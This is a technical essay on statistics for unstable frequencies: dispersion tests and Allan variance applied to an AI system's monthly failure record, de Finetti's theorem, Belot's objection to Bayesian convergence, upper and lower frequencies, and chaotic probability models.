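| 2 | 104 | 1.04% | 1.02% |
| 3 | 97 | 0.97% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 131 | 1.31% | 1.08% |
| 5 | 150 | 1.50% | 1.16% |
| 6 | 142 | 1.42% | 1.21% |
| 7 | 95 | 0.95% | 1.17% |
| 8 | 80 | 0.80% | 1.12% |
| 9 | 88 | 0.88% | 1.10% |
| 10 | 120 | 1.20% | 1.11% |
| 11 | 139 | 1.39% | 1.13% |
| 12 | 122 | 1.22% | 1.14% |

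The running frequency looks stable and ends at 1.14%, while the monthly rates range from 0.80% to 1.50%. Between months 8 and 11, the monthly rate rises by almost three quarters, but the running frequency rises only from 1.12% to 1.13%.

A dispersion test compares the variation between months with the variation that chance alone would produce. Let $f_i$ be the number of failures in month $i$, $\bar f = 114$ the monthly average and $r = 0.0114$ the overall rate. The statistic is

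$$X^2 = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}{\bar f\,(1-r)} = \frac{5872}{112.7} \approx 52.$$

If every interaction had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, $X^2$ would average 11. This is the test's degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of months because the average $\bar f$ comes from the same data. $X^2$ would exceed 19.7 only 5% of the time and reach 52 about once in four million such records. A constant rate with independent failures therefore does not fit this year's data.

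The test also gives a rough estimate of how much the rate moved. Chance alone would give the monthly counts a standard deviation of about 10.6, but the actual figure is 23.1. Subtracting the chance variance from the actual variance leaves a standard deviation of about 20 failures, so the underlying rate was typically about 0.2 percentage points above or below its average.

None of this shows that the frequency will fail to settle. If the same twelve counts recurred every year, the running frequency would converge to 1.14%. A low statistic would not have shown that the rate was constant, either. If the underlying monthly rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the test would detect the variation only about one time in seven.

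### How long to average

The dispersion test ignores the order of the months, so it would still give 52 if we shuffled them. But the order matters to anyone deciding how much past data to average. In this record, three months of low rates alternate with three months of high ones.

The physicist David Allan introduced a measure in 1966 that takes account of order. Allan was studying atomic clocks, whose rates wander so much that their ordinary variance can keep growing as the record gets longer. Let $y_k$ be the failure rate over the $m$ months that start with month $k$. The Allan variance is half the average squared difference between adjacent blocks:

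$$\sigma^2(m) = \tfrac12 \,\text{average of } (y_{k+m} - y_k)^2.$$

The average runs over every possible starting month. The square root of the Allan variance is the Allan deviation. With a constant rate and independent trials, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, because longer blocks average out more chance variation.

| Block length | Allan deviation in the record | Expected with a constant rate |
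|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.16 points | 0.11 points |
| 2 months | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 months | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 months | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 months | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Here, a two- or three-month average predicts the next two or three months less well than one month's rate predicts the next month's. Blocks of that length fall mostly within a single high or low spell, and the next block tends to fall within the opposite one. The deviation drops again for longer blocks because they include parts of both high and low spells. The last figure comes from a single comparison between the two halves of the year, so it is weak evidence about whether six-month averages will stay close to each other.

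With steady drift, the curve has a clear low point. Suppose the current rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a month. The chance part of the Allan variance falls as $0.0113/m$, in squared percentage points, while the drift contributes $0.02^2 m^2/2$. Their sum is smallest at about $m = 3$. Averaging over more than three months then adds more error from outdated data than the extra trials remove.

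### Other reasons for a high statistic

The two peaks in the record are six months apart and could be seasonal. For example, students may send harder requests before exams. A one-year record contains each calendar month only once, so the evaluator cannot tell a yearly pattern from a single unusual spring. Comparing each month with the same month a year later would help.

Related failures can look like a changing rate. If failures always come in batches of five, perhaps because a user whose request fails tries it again four times, the variance of the monthly counts is about five times as large as the test assumes. A statistic of 52 is then equivalent to about 10, which is ordinary on 11 degrees of freedom. Random sampling gives some protection. If the 10,000 sampled interactions are 1% of the traffic, a batch of five will rarely contribute more than one failure, but an outage that causes 2,000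 failures will still contribute about 20.

The measurement may also have changed. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.4% throughout, and an automated grader catches 70% of failures until an update in month 4 and all of them afterward. The recorded rate jumps from about 1% to 1.4%, much as it does in this record, although the system has not changed. An evaluator who has kept the old outputs can check for this by regrading some of them with the updated grader.

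Finally, the evaluator has to choose the blocks before looking at the data. Grouped into quarters, the record gives a statistic of about 47 on 3 degrees of freedom, against a cut-off of 7.8. Grouped into three blocks of four months, it has 432, 467 and 469 failures, and the statistic is only 1.9, against a cut-off of 6.0. Someone who tried both groupings could report whichever result they preferred. Comparing only the highest and lowest months is just as misleading. Even when the rate is constant, an ordinary 5% test on those two months out of twelve finds a "significant" difference about 70% of the time. Repeating the dispersion test every month also raises the false-alarm rate, so live monitoring needs anytime-valid tests.

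### When order seems irrelevant

Some analysts are committed to a limit before they see any data. One example is an analyst who thinks the order of the trials carries no information, and so considers any two records of the same length with the same number of successes equally probable. Such beliefs are called exchangeable. For three trials with one success, this analyst gives 100, 010 and 001 the same probability.

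Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence always have a particular form. The analyst must reason as if someone had first drawn a rate $p$ at random and then run independent trials with that rate. For a sequence of $n$ trials with $k$ successes,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $\mu$ describes the analyst's uncertainty about the rate. Whatever the rate, the strong law of large numbers gives convergence probability 1. The analyst may have no idea where the frequency will settle, but must be certain that it will.

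The commitment also applies to finite records. Exchangeability gives every pair of trials the same covariance, and from this it follows that, for any $n < m$,

$$E\left[(r_n - r_m)^2\right] \le \frac14\left(\frac1n - \frac1m\right).$$

Before the first trial, the analyst must therefore expect the running frequency at trial 10,000 to be within about half a percentage point of its value at any later trial.

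The certainty that frequencies will settle to a limit comes from the judgement that order is irrelevant. De Finetti did not regard it as a discovery about the world, and Fröhlich and Williamson quote his remark that the force of the "stability of frequencies" as a principle is "completely illusory". The twelve-month record counts against treating order as irrelevant, since some months had far more failures than others. An evaluator could still treat order as irrelevant within each month. That weaker judgement implies nothing about how the rate will change from one month to the next, so it does not commit the evaluator to a limit.

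### Belot's objection

An analyst who does not assume exchangeability can doubt that the frequency will settle. But Belot argues that Bayesians are still overconfident in another way, because they must be certain that their opinions on such questions will end up correct.

A Bayesian in this setting starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all infinite sequences, and updates it after each trial. The updated distribution gives a probability to any given claim about the whole sequence, such as the claim that the frequency settles. By a theorem of Paul Lévy's, the Bayesian must give probability 1 to that updated probability converging to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

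Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, the record comes from a fair coin, and the frequency of heads settles. Under the second, it comes from the two coins of Cozman and Chrisman, used in ever longer stretches, and the frequency never settles. A long enough record typical of either hypothesis will make that hypothesis the more probable one. An adversary can therefore alternate between ever longer spells typical of each hypothesis, and the Bayesian's opinion will go back and forth forever. The Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of all sequences that have this effect.

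Belot calls a prior open-minded about a claim if, after any finite record, further data could still move the claim's probability to the other side of 1/2. For such priors, the sequences that make the probability keep crossing 1/2 forever are typical in the topological sense. Any other method that stays open-minded also fails on a typical sequence, but Belot objects that only Bayesians must give probability zero to their own failure. Adjusting the prior to handle some of the troublesome sequences does not help, because it will still fail on infinitely many others.

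Belot finds it implausible that Bayesians should forbid open-minded priors. His example is a record of which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet, second by second. An astronomer may think the motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic with a very complicated pattern. Belot sees no reason why some finite stretch of data should have to close that question permanently.

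### Replies to the objection

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2018) argues that Belot's topological standard defeats its own purpose, because it would require a belief far more dogmatic than the confidence he objects to. If Bayesians had to give probability zero to every topologically negligible set, they would have to be certain that the running frequency will forever swing back and forth, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, since the sequences that do anything else form such a set.

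But Nielsen and Stewart (2019) point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot's argument needs only a weaker standard, that doubt about one's eventual success be permissible in some cases. A Bayesian can be certain that a fair coin's frequency settles and still object to a theory that forbids everyone to doubt their own method.

Nielsen and Stewart develop their own answer from one in *Bayesian Humility* (Elga, 2016), which gives up countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. The rule excludes a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because the tickets' equal probabilities would sum to either zero or infinity, not one. Without the rule, Lévy's theorem doesn't always hold, and a Bayesian can give positive probability to never reaching the truth.

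Limiting frequencies provide some independent support for dropping countable additivity. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., each number has a limiting frequency of zero, but the whole numbers together have a limiting frequency of one. Fröhlich and colleagues note that countable additivity does not arise naturally from limiting frequencies, and that the strong law of large numbers depends on it. Without it, an analyst with exchangeable beliefs need not be certain that the frequency has a limit. The analyst must still expect any two late frequencies to be close, because the inequality for $r_n$ and $r_m$ involves only finitely many trials and so still holds.

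Without the rule, however, an opinion can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Gong and colleagues (2020) show this in *Deceptive Credences* for the modest priors proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart. This is arguably worse than switching forever, since someone whose opinion keeps switching at least has a sign that something is wrong.

*Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) describes two other replies that change the framework further. Brian Weatherson replaces the single prior with a set of priors. Simon Huttegger removes distinctions between events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart. These include the distinction between settled and unsettled sequences, so his proposal removes the question of whether a sequence settles instead of answering it.

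This matters little for most practical purposes. Zaffora Blando shows that Belot's problem arises for some sufficiently complex questions, but that for several classes of simpler ones a Bayesian also reaches the truth on topologically typical sequences. The simplest questions, such as whether a system will fail in more than 2% of its next 100,000 interactions, can be answered after a known number of trials. Any Bayesian who gave the actual outcomes a positive probability will then know the answer.

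## Describing a record by its upper and lower frequencies

An evaluator who doubts that a frequency will settle can describe the range in which it keeps moving. The models in this section use the set of the frequency's cluster points in place of a limit. They take the lower frequency of an event $A$ as its lower probability, $\underline P(A)$, and the upper frequency as its upper probability, $\overline P(A)$.

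In the doubling blocks, success has a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 2/3. Failure has the same two values, because the share of failures is highest when the share of successes is lowest. In general, $\underline P(A) = 1 - \overline P(\text{not } A)$. The upper probabilities of success and failure add up to 4/3 and the lower ones to 2/3, whereas ordinary probabilities add up to 1.

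### Upper expectations and coherence

The same idea applies to costs. If an insurer pays €6 for every failure in the doubling blocks, its average cost per trial keeps moving between €2 and €4. The upper expectation $\overline E(X)$ of a cost $X$ is the largest cluster point of its running average, here €4, and the lower expectation is the smallest, here €2.

Upper expectations first became prominent in a theory of belief that Walley published in 1991. In that theory, $\overline E(X)$ is the smallest payment for which a person would take on the uncertain cost $X$. Walley called such prices coherent if they meet three conditions for all bounded costs $X$ and $Y$:

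1. $\overline E(X)$ is no greater than the largest value $X$ can take.
2. $\overline E(cX) = c\,\overline E(X)$ for every positive number $c$.
3. $\overline E(X+Y) \le \overline E(X) + \overline E(Y)$.

The third condition is an inequality because two costs can offset each other. Let $X$ be a cost of €6 for each failure in the doubling blocks and $Y$ a cost of €3 for each success. Their upper expectations are €4 and €2. The combined cost is €3 on every trial plus another €3 on each failure, so its upper expectation is 3 + 3 × 2/3 = €5. This is less than the €6 sum of the separate upper expectations because failures and successes cannot both make up two thirds of the record at the same time.

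Fröhlich and colleagues justify the upper expectation without appealing to belief. Suppose the insurer covers the cost $X$ in every trial for a fixed fee. They call this arrangement acceptable if the largest cluster point of the insurer's average net loss is at most zero. The smallest acceptable fee is $\overline E(X)$, which is €4 for the doubling blocks. At €3.90, the insurer would have lost an average of 10 cents per trial by the end of every block of failures. The total loss would be about €105,000 after 1,048,575 trials and about four times as much after the next such block.

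This criterion concerns only the average, so an insurer who charges an acceptable fee can still run up unlimited debt, as long as the debt grows more slowly than the number of trials.

### From intervals for one trial to a set for the whole record

The first frequency-based theory of this kind started from a single trial rather than a sequence. In *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (1982), Walley and Fine assigned a lower and an upper probability to one trial, then modelled endless independent repetitions of it. They took these probabilities to be propensities, or tendencies of the physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. Their models favour unstable frequencies, in a technical sense explained below, so they argued that an objective view of probability does not require probabilities that add up to 1.

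In a series of papers that began in 1986, Ivanenko and Labkovsky worked in the opposite direction. They started from the sequence of outcomes, with no probabilities behind it, and called its set of cluster points its "statistical regularity". Specialists in imprecise probability seem not to have known this work, which is hard to read because it replaces sequences with sampling nets, which are more general. In 2000, Ivanenko and Bertrand Munier derived the upper expectation from axioms, one of which they called the "principle of guaranteed result". Fröhlich and colleagues found this principle "rather mysterious" and used the argument about acceptable fees instead.

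Their 2023 paper joins Ivanenko's construction to Walley's theory. They also prefer to start from the sequence, because they find it unclear what an interval-valued propensity would mean. This avoids assuming that such propensities exist, but a set of cluster points implies nothing about any particular hundred trials, whereas Walley and Fine's models give upper and lower probabilities for what will happen in the next hundred.

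### Why the largest long-run average is coherent

The main result of Fröhlich and colleagues is that the largest long-run average always satisfies Walley's conditions, whatever the sequence. The argument has four steps:

1. After $n$ trials, the running frequencies of all possible outcomes form an ordinary probability distribution $P_n$. The average cost so far is the expected cost under $P_n$.
2. The distributions $P_1, P_2, \dots$ have at least one cluster point, and every cluster point is itself a probability distribution. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, it may lack countable additivity.
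3. Expected cost changes continuously with the distribution. The cluster points of the average cost are therefore the expected costs under the cluster points of $P_n$.
4. So $\overline E(X)$ is the largest expected cost over a set of probabilities. Such a maximum is always coherent. For example, no distribution in the set can give $X + Y$ an expected cost above $\overline E(X) + \overline E(Y)$, because it gives $X$ at most the first amount and $Y$ at most the second.

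With only two outcomes, the upper and lower frequencies of one of them determine the whole set, apart from the values in between, but with three or more outcomes, upper and lower frequencies are not enough to determine it. Suppose each trial ends in a severe failure, a minor failure or a success, and the running frequencies in two records keep moving in straight lines between the following points.

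| | Severe, minor, success | Severe, minor, success | Severe, minor, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 |
| Record 2 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |

In both records, each outcome's frequency ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, so every event has the same upper and lower probabilities in one record as in the other. But if a severe failure costs €2 and a minor one €1, the upper expectation is €1.33 in the first record and €1.17 in the second. The difference arises because, when severe failures are most frequent, minor failures are more common in the first record than in the second. An evaluator who reports only a range for each outcome loses this information.

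### Conditioning on an event

An evaluator may also want the frequency of failures among coding requests alone. After each request, this is the number of failed coding requests divided by the number of coding requests so far. If $A$ is a failure and $B$ a coding request, the upper conditional probability $\overline P(A \mid B)$ is the largest cluster point of this ratio.

Fröhlich and colleagues prove that this count agrees with the generalised Bayes rule, the standard method of updating a set of probabilities, if $B$'s lower frequency is above zero. The rule computes the ordinary conditional probability, $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$, for each distribution in the set and takes the largest result.

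Applying the division to the upper and lower probabilities instead gives misleading answers. Suppose coding requests and other requests arrive in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the last, and a system fails on 3% of coding requests. In the long run, the share of coding requests in the record keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, and the share of failed coding requests between 1% and 2%. Dividing the largest share of failed coding requests by the smallest share of coding requests gives an upper bound of 6%, and dividing the smallest by the largest gives a lower bound of 1.5%. But the frequency of failure among coding requests settles at 3%, because the two shares rise and fall together.

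Walley stated the rule as an equation for the conditional value $\alpha$:

$$\overline E\big(1_B\,(1_A - \alpha)\big) = 0,$$

where $1_A$ is 1 if $A$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $1_B$. It describes a bet on $A$ at price $\alpha$ that the parties call off unless $B$ occurs. In the example, if coding requests make up a share $b$ of the record, the average payoff is $b\,(0.03 - \alpha)$. Its largest cluster point is zero only when $\alpha$ is 3%, even though $b$ never settles.

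Conditioning can also turn a settled frequency into an unsettled one. In an earlier example, two events each occurred on half of all trials in the limit, while the frequency with which they occurred together kept swinging between 1/6 and 1/3. The frequency of the second event therefore swings between 1/3 and 2/3 among the trials on which the first occurs, and also among those on which it does not. Learning whether the first event occurred thus replaces a precise 1/2 for the second with a wide range, whatever the answer, an effect known as dilation.

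Fröhlich and colleagues call $B$ irrelevant to $A$ if conditioning on $B$ leaves the upper probability of $A$ unchanged. Independence then splits into two relations, because $B$ can be irrelevant to $A$ while $A$ is relevant to $B$. Suppose half of all requests arrive at night, and a system's failure rates swing between two extremes. At one extreme, the system has failed on 4% of requests both by day and by night. At the other, it has failed on 3% of night requests and 1% of day requests. The upper frequency of failure is 4% both overall and at night, so night is irrelevant to failure. But failure is relevant to night, because night requests make up half of all requests and as much as three quarters of failures.

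The counting definition also works when $B$ is so rare that its frequency tends to zero, a case where the standard theory leaves the conditional probability arbitrary. This is of limited use, because if $B$ occurs only once and $A$ occurs with it, the conditional probability of $A$ is 1.

### Building a sequence for a given set

Fröhlich and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, every coherent upper expectation is the largest long-run average of some sequence.

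To build such a sequence, one can add trials whose outcomes occur in proportions $q$, which moves the running frequencies in a straight line toward $q$. After $n$ trials, another $9n$ cover nine tenths of the distance. One can therefore choose a ring of target distributions along the boundary of the given set and move the frequencies toward each in turn. Each new lap uses more closely spaced targets and approaches them more closely, so the boundary becomes the set of cluster points. (With four or more outcomes, the boundary is a surface, which the path must cover ever more densely.) The boundary is enough because the largest expected loss over a closed convex set always occurs there.

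Someone who expresses beliefs as a set of probabilities can therefore be understood as reasoning about a possible record. Walley and Fine had already proved a similar result, but only for the upper probabilities of events. In 1991, Adrian Papamarcou and Fine strengthened that version with sequences whose upper probabilities stay the same under any countable list of selection rules. These theorems show that some sequence could produce anything the coherence conditions permit, but not that real processes produce such sequences.

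### The trouble with stationary models

Some processes seem to have unstable averages even though nothing about them appears to change. The usual example is flicker noise, a slow fluctuation in electronic devices. Its Allan variance suggests that long-run averages do not settle, while physical considerations suggest that they stay bounded. Kumar and Fine (1985), in *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages*, looked for a stationary model of such a process, meaning one in which a given pattern of outcomes is equally probable wherever in the sequence it starts.

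An ordinary stationary probability model can't describe frequencies that never settle, because Birkhoff's ergodic theorem implies that the averages of a bounded stationary process converge with probability 1. Kumar and Fine therefore looked for a stationary lower probability that assigns 1 to the event that the running frequency has no limit.

One example uses every ordinary model of independent trials in which the chance of success always lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and the running average of that chance has 1/3 and 2/3 as its lower and upper limits. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any of these models gives it. Every model gives probability 1 to the event that the frequency of success diverges, so the lower probability of that event is also 1. The lower probability is also stationary, although none of the individual models is.

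This example has a defect. Consider the event that the running frequency exceeds 60% at some point after trial 1,000. Every model in the collection gives it probability 1, so its lower probability is 1. Now require this to happen by a deadline, such as trial one billion. Some model in the collection keeps the chance of success at 1/3 until after the deadline, and it gives the event a probability below $10^{-60}$. The same holds for any deadline, however late, so the lower probability stays near zero until the deadline is removed, when it jumps to 1. Kumar and Fine wanted to exclude such jumps with a condition called continuity from below, because without it a claim about the endless sequence has no connection to what could be observed in a finite record.

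They then proved that a lower probability gives divergence the value 0 if it is stationary, continuous from below and dominated. A lower probability is dominated if some ordinary probability distribution gives every event at least as high a value. The proof averages the dominating distribution over later and later starting points, which produces a stationary distribution that still dominates the lower probability. Any stationary probability distribution gives divergence probability 0, so the lower probability of divergence must also be 0.

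Keeping stationarity and continuity therefore requires a lower probability that is not dominated by any ordinary probability. Kumar and Fine called the class of such lower probabilities "ill-understood", but in 1991 Papamarcou and Fine showed that it contains models of the required kind.

Undominated lower probabilities are awkward because they can lead someone to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose there are seven possible outcomes and seven groups of three, any two of which share an outcome: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Let the certain event have lower probability 1, every other event that contains a whole group 1/2, and all remaining events 0. This satisfies the basic axioms in Kumar and Fine, since no two disjoint events can both have a lower probability of 1/2. A person with these lower probabilities will pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns €1 if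 the outcome falls in a given group. The seven tickets, one for each group, cost €3.50 in total, but they always return €3 because every outcome belongs to exactly three groups.

Fröhlich and Williamson would rather give up stationarity. If the chance of success may change from trial to trial, as with Cozman and Chrisman's two coins, an ordinary probability model can be continuous and still assign probability 1 to divergence. Giving up stationarity is easy to accept for records of human behaviour, where conditions plainly change, but harder for flicker noise, because nobody has identified what would be changing.

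### Estimating the upper and lower frequency

Walley and Fine proposed estimating the lower frequency by the smallest running frequency since some starting point:

$$\underline r_n = \min\{\,r_j : k(n) \le j \le n\,\}.$$

The largest value over the same stretch estimates the upper frequency. The starting point $k(n)$ must grow without limit, so that the erratic early values eventually drop out. It must also grow more slowly than $n$, so that the ratio $n/k(n)$ grows without limit too. The square root of $n$ meets both requirements.

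On the doubling blocks, this works well. At trial 10,000 the stretch begins at trial 100, and the estimates are 0.333 and 0.669.

In the evaluator's twelve-month record, the running frequency at the end of each month from month 4 onward ranged from 1.08% to 1.21%. The monthly rates ranged from 0.80% to 1.50%, a range more than five times as wide. Because the running frequency combines each month with all earlier ones, this estimated range is no guide to how bad the next month could be.

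The estimate also depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from month 1 gives a range of 1.00% to 1.21%, and starting from month 8 gives 1.10% to 1.14%. The square-root rule would start at trial 346, when the evaluator had seen only three or four failures and the running frequency had a typical error of half a percentage point. Much of the resulting range could be noise.

### When the estimator fails

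The estimator fails if the swings are slow enough. Suppose the running frequency is 2/3 at trial 1,000 and stays there until trial one million. At trial one million, the square-root rule uses the stretch from trial 1,000 onward, so both estimates are 2/3. Then a million failures in a row bring the frequency down to 1/3 at trial two million. If it stays there until trial four trillion, both estimates will be 1/3. The pattern can continue forever, with each steady period lasting until the square of the trial number at which it began. Both estimates keep moving between 1/3 and 2/3, and neither settles on the value it is meant to estimate.

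Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for every rule $k(n)$ for choosing the starting point, there are sequences on which the estimate never converges. In their models of an unsettled event, the lower probability that the estimate converges is zero. The smallest cluster point of the estimates always equals the lower frequency, but this property is much weaker than convergence, and the plain running frequency has it too. They conjecture that no reasonable estimator can do better across all such models.

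Walley and Fine had proved a positive result, but in a special sense. Under their model, if $k(n)$ grows faster than the logarithm of $n$ and more slowly than $n$, then in all but some extreme cases

$$\frac{\underline P(\text{estimate misses by more than } \delta)}{\underline P(\text{estimate is within } \delta)} \to 0$$

for every margin $\delta$. They say that such a model favours accurate estimates, and it favours unstable frequencies in the same sense. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) still presents this as the sense in which the estimator succeeds. But the guarantee compares two lower probabilities, and both can tend to zero. If the model allows the chance of success to be 2/3 on every trial, the lower probability of an estimate near 1/3 vanishes. A small ratio then gives an evaluator little reason to trust the estimate.

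Fröhlich and Williamson give two reasons for hope. The first comes from Kumar and Fine, who chose a starting rule first and then built the model only from processes on which it works. In practice, this means assuming a bound on how slow the swings can be. For example, if every full swing is complete by the time the record has grown tenfold, the stretch from $n/10$ to $n$ always contains values close to both extremes.

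The second reason is that few decisions require the upper and lower frequencies. They matter when someone must issue one fixed forecast and will judge it by its results over the whole record, as an insurer with a fixed premium might. Fröhlich and Williamson think that when forecasts can change, the aim should be a method that performs well even if the frequencies have no limit, whether or not it estimates their range. This reason seems the stronger one for an evaluator who can update a forecast every month.

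### Order, weights and finite records

In 2009, the philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against defining probability by frequencies in a hypothetical endless sequence. One is that the limit may not exist, which would leave the probability undefined. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, reply that every sequence has a set of cluster points, which can replace the limit. Other objections to limits also apply to sets of cluster points.

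The set of cluster points depends on the order of the trials. The doubling blocks contain infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures, so one can rearrange them to alternate strictly, and the frequency then settles at 1/2. This dependence is reasonable for trials that follow one another in time, because their order shows how conditions changed. If no trial moves by more than 1,000 places, the cluster points stay the same, and the running frequency at trial one million changes by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But a log sorted by customer can give a different set from the same log sorted by date, so an evaluator has to state which order applies. For a batch of test questions with no natural order, the only meaningful frequency is that of the whole batch.

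A second objection is that another way of averaging may produce a limit. For the insurer whose number of policies doubles every year, the share of policies with a claim never settles, but the average of the yearly rates settles at 1.5%. If the doubling blocks all count equally, whatever their length, the frequency of success settles at 1/2. It also settles at 1/2 if trial $i$ is weighted by $1/i$.

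The choice of weights should depend on what the average is for. The insurer pays claims on policies, so it should count policies. If premiums cover claims at a rate of 1.5%, total claims will exceed total premiums by about 11% after every bad year, and the shortfall will roughly quadruple each time. Someone who wants to know whether bad years are as common as good ones should count years. Changing the weights does not solve the problem in general, because even with weights of $1/i$, some sequences with faster-growing blocks have averages that never settle. Mathematicians can extend the notion of a limit so that every bounded sequence has one, but this involves an arbitrary choice. Depending on that choice, the limiting frequency of success in the doubling blocks can be any value from 1/3 to 2/3.

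The most serious objection is that limits imply nothing about finite records. Hájek argues that a definition based on hypothetical endless sequences loses the link to observation that made frequencies attractive. Marco Cattaneo concluded in 2017 that imprecise probabilities have no "generally valid, clear empirical meaning". The earlier reply of Fröhlich and colleagues, that settled and unsettled sequences are both idealisations of a long record, applies here too.

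That answer shows that upper and lower frequencies are no worse in this respect than ordinary probabilities defined by limits, but it does not give an evaluator a way to learn them. Statisticians who assume a single fixed chance and independent trials can calculate how far a frequency is likely to be from its limit after 10,000 trials. They cannot make such a calculation for the set of cluster points without adding an assumption, for instance about how fast the frequency swings. Fröhlich and colleagues concede this. They call their theory a first step and expect its empirical content to come from assumptions about how frequencies behave under selection rules.

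## Modelling outcomes as drawn from a set of probabilities

Pablo Fierens, Leandro Rego and Terrence Fine developed an alternative to cluster points called a chaotic probability model. It also uses a set of probabilities, but it applies to finite records and is based on subsequences instead of the whole record. Fierens and Fine (2003) introduced it in *Towards a Chaotic Probability Model for Frequentist Probability* for physical sources that are stable but produce highly irregular data.

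### How the model produces outcomes

The model consists of a set $M$ of probability distributions for a single trial. Fierens (2007), in *An extension of chaotic probability models to real-valued variables*, gives the procedure that generates a record of $n$ outcomes. For each trial $k$ from 1 to $n$:

1. Choose a distribution $\nu_k$ from $M$ on the basis of the earlier outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}$.
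2. Draw the outcome $x_k$ from $\nu_k$.

Some function $F$ makes the choice in step 1 by assigning a member of $M$ to every possible past. For any particular $F$, the procedure is an ordinary random process, and the probability of a record is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \nu_1(x_1)\,\nu_2(x_2)\cdots\nu_n(x_n).$$

The modeller does not know $F$, does not try to find it, and does not assign probabilities to the possible choices of $F$. The model includes every process that some choice of $F$ could produce.

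Suppose $M$ has two members, one with a 0.3 chance of success and the other with 0.7. A conventional statistician could start from the same two numbers but would assume that one of them, not yet known, is the true chance on every trial. A thousand trials would then be enough to tell which, because the frequency would be close to either 0.3 or 0.7. A frequency of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence against both. In the chaotic model, any frequency from 0.3 to 0.7 is unsurprising, because $F$ may use the two members in any proportion. Fierens and Fine hold that no single member adequately describes the source.

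The term "chaotic probability" has little to do with chaos in dynamics. A chaotic dynamical system follows a fixed rule without randomness, and its orbits are hard to predict because small differences in the starting state grow. In a chaotic probability model, the outcome is random even for someone who knows the past and $F$, and $F$ may be very simple. Fierens chose the word "chaotic" to distinguish this interpretation of a set of probabilities from others. He also describes the procedure as instrumental, meaning that a user need not believe that nature really picks a distribution before each trial.

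### How selection rules make the set visible

Suppose a trainee relaxes after a success and concentrates after a failure, so that the chance of success is 0.3 after a success and 0.7 after a failure. The running frequency of successes settles at a value $r$ that satisfies $r = 0.3r + 0.7(1-r)$, so $r = 1/2$. Over 100,000 trials, it looks like the running frequency of heads for a fair coin.

Two selection rules show the difference. "Take every trial that follows a success" selects about 50,000 trials with a success rate close to 0.3, and "take every trial that follows a failure" selects the rest, with a rate close to 0.7. But "take every odd trial" gives 1/2, as does any other rule that depends only on the trial number and selects enough trials.

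Fierens and Fine call a set of probabilities visible to a family of rules for selecting trials if, with high probability, every member of the set is close to the frequencies on the trials selected by at least one rule that selects enough of them. They call a process temporally homogeneous for a family if all the rules in the family that select enough trials give nearly the same frequencies. In the trainee's record, the set is visible to the two rules that select trials by the previous outcome, but the record is temporally homogeneous for a family of rules that select by trial number.

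Fierens proves that both can be true of a single process whichever finite family of rules an analyst starts with. The construction takes one distribution as a default and then repeats the following steps:

1. Before each trial, find the rules in the family that would select it.
2. If the average chance over the trials selected so far is too far from the default for any of these rules, use the default for this trial.
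3. Otherwise, use whichever member of the set has had the fewest turns.

All the analyst's rules then give frequencies near the default probability, although every probability in the set is used on many trials. A second family of rules, which select the trials that use a given probability, reveals the whole set. The construction works for any finite number of analyst's rules, but more rules require a longer record. An evaluator who finds no difference among a fixed list of subgroups has therefore not shown that the chance of failure is constant.

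A rule can also select trials with different chances. Selecting all of the trainee's trials gives a frequency of 0.5, although the chance on each trial is either 0.3 or 0.7. An analyst who collects the frequencies along many rules will therefore tend to find values between these two, and will usually report the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of only its ends.

### How far to trust a selected frequency

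Chance can also make a frequency along a rule misleading. The frequency should be compared with $\bar\nu$, the average chance over the trials that the rule selected. Nobody observes $\bar\nu$, but Fierens gives a bound on how far the observed frequency is likely to be from it.

His 2007 version covers numerical outcomes as well as successes and failures. The analyst lists a finite number of functions of the outcome, such as the cost of a repair, capped at some maximum, and whether it exceeded €100. Let $J$ be the number of functions, $R$ the number of rules, and $\beta$ the largest absolute value that any of the functions can take. For every possible $F$, the probability that some rule selecting at least $m$ of the $n$ trials gives an average that misses $\bar\nu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

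$$2JR\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 m^2}{8\beta^2 n}\right).$$

With 100,000 trials, a tolerance of 0.05, one function bounded by 1 and one rule that selects every trial, the exponent is −31.25 and the bound is about $5\times10^{-14}$, so an error larger than the tolerance is practically impossible. If the rule selects only 20,000 of the trials, the exponent is −1.25 and the bound is 0.57, which is too large to be useful.

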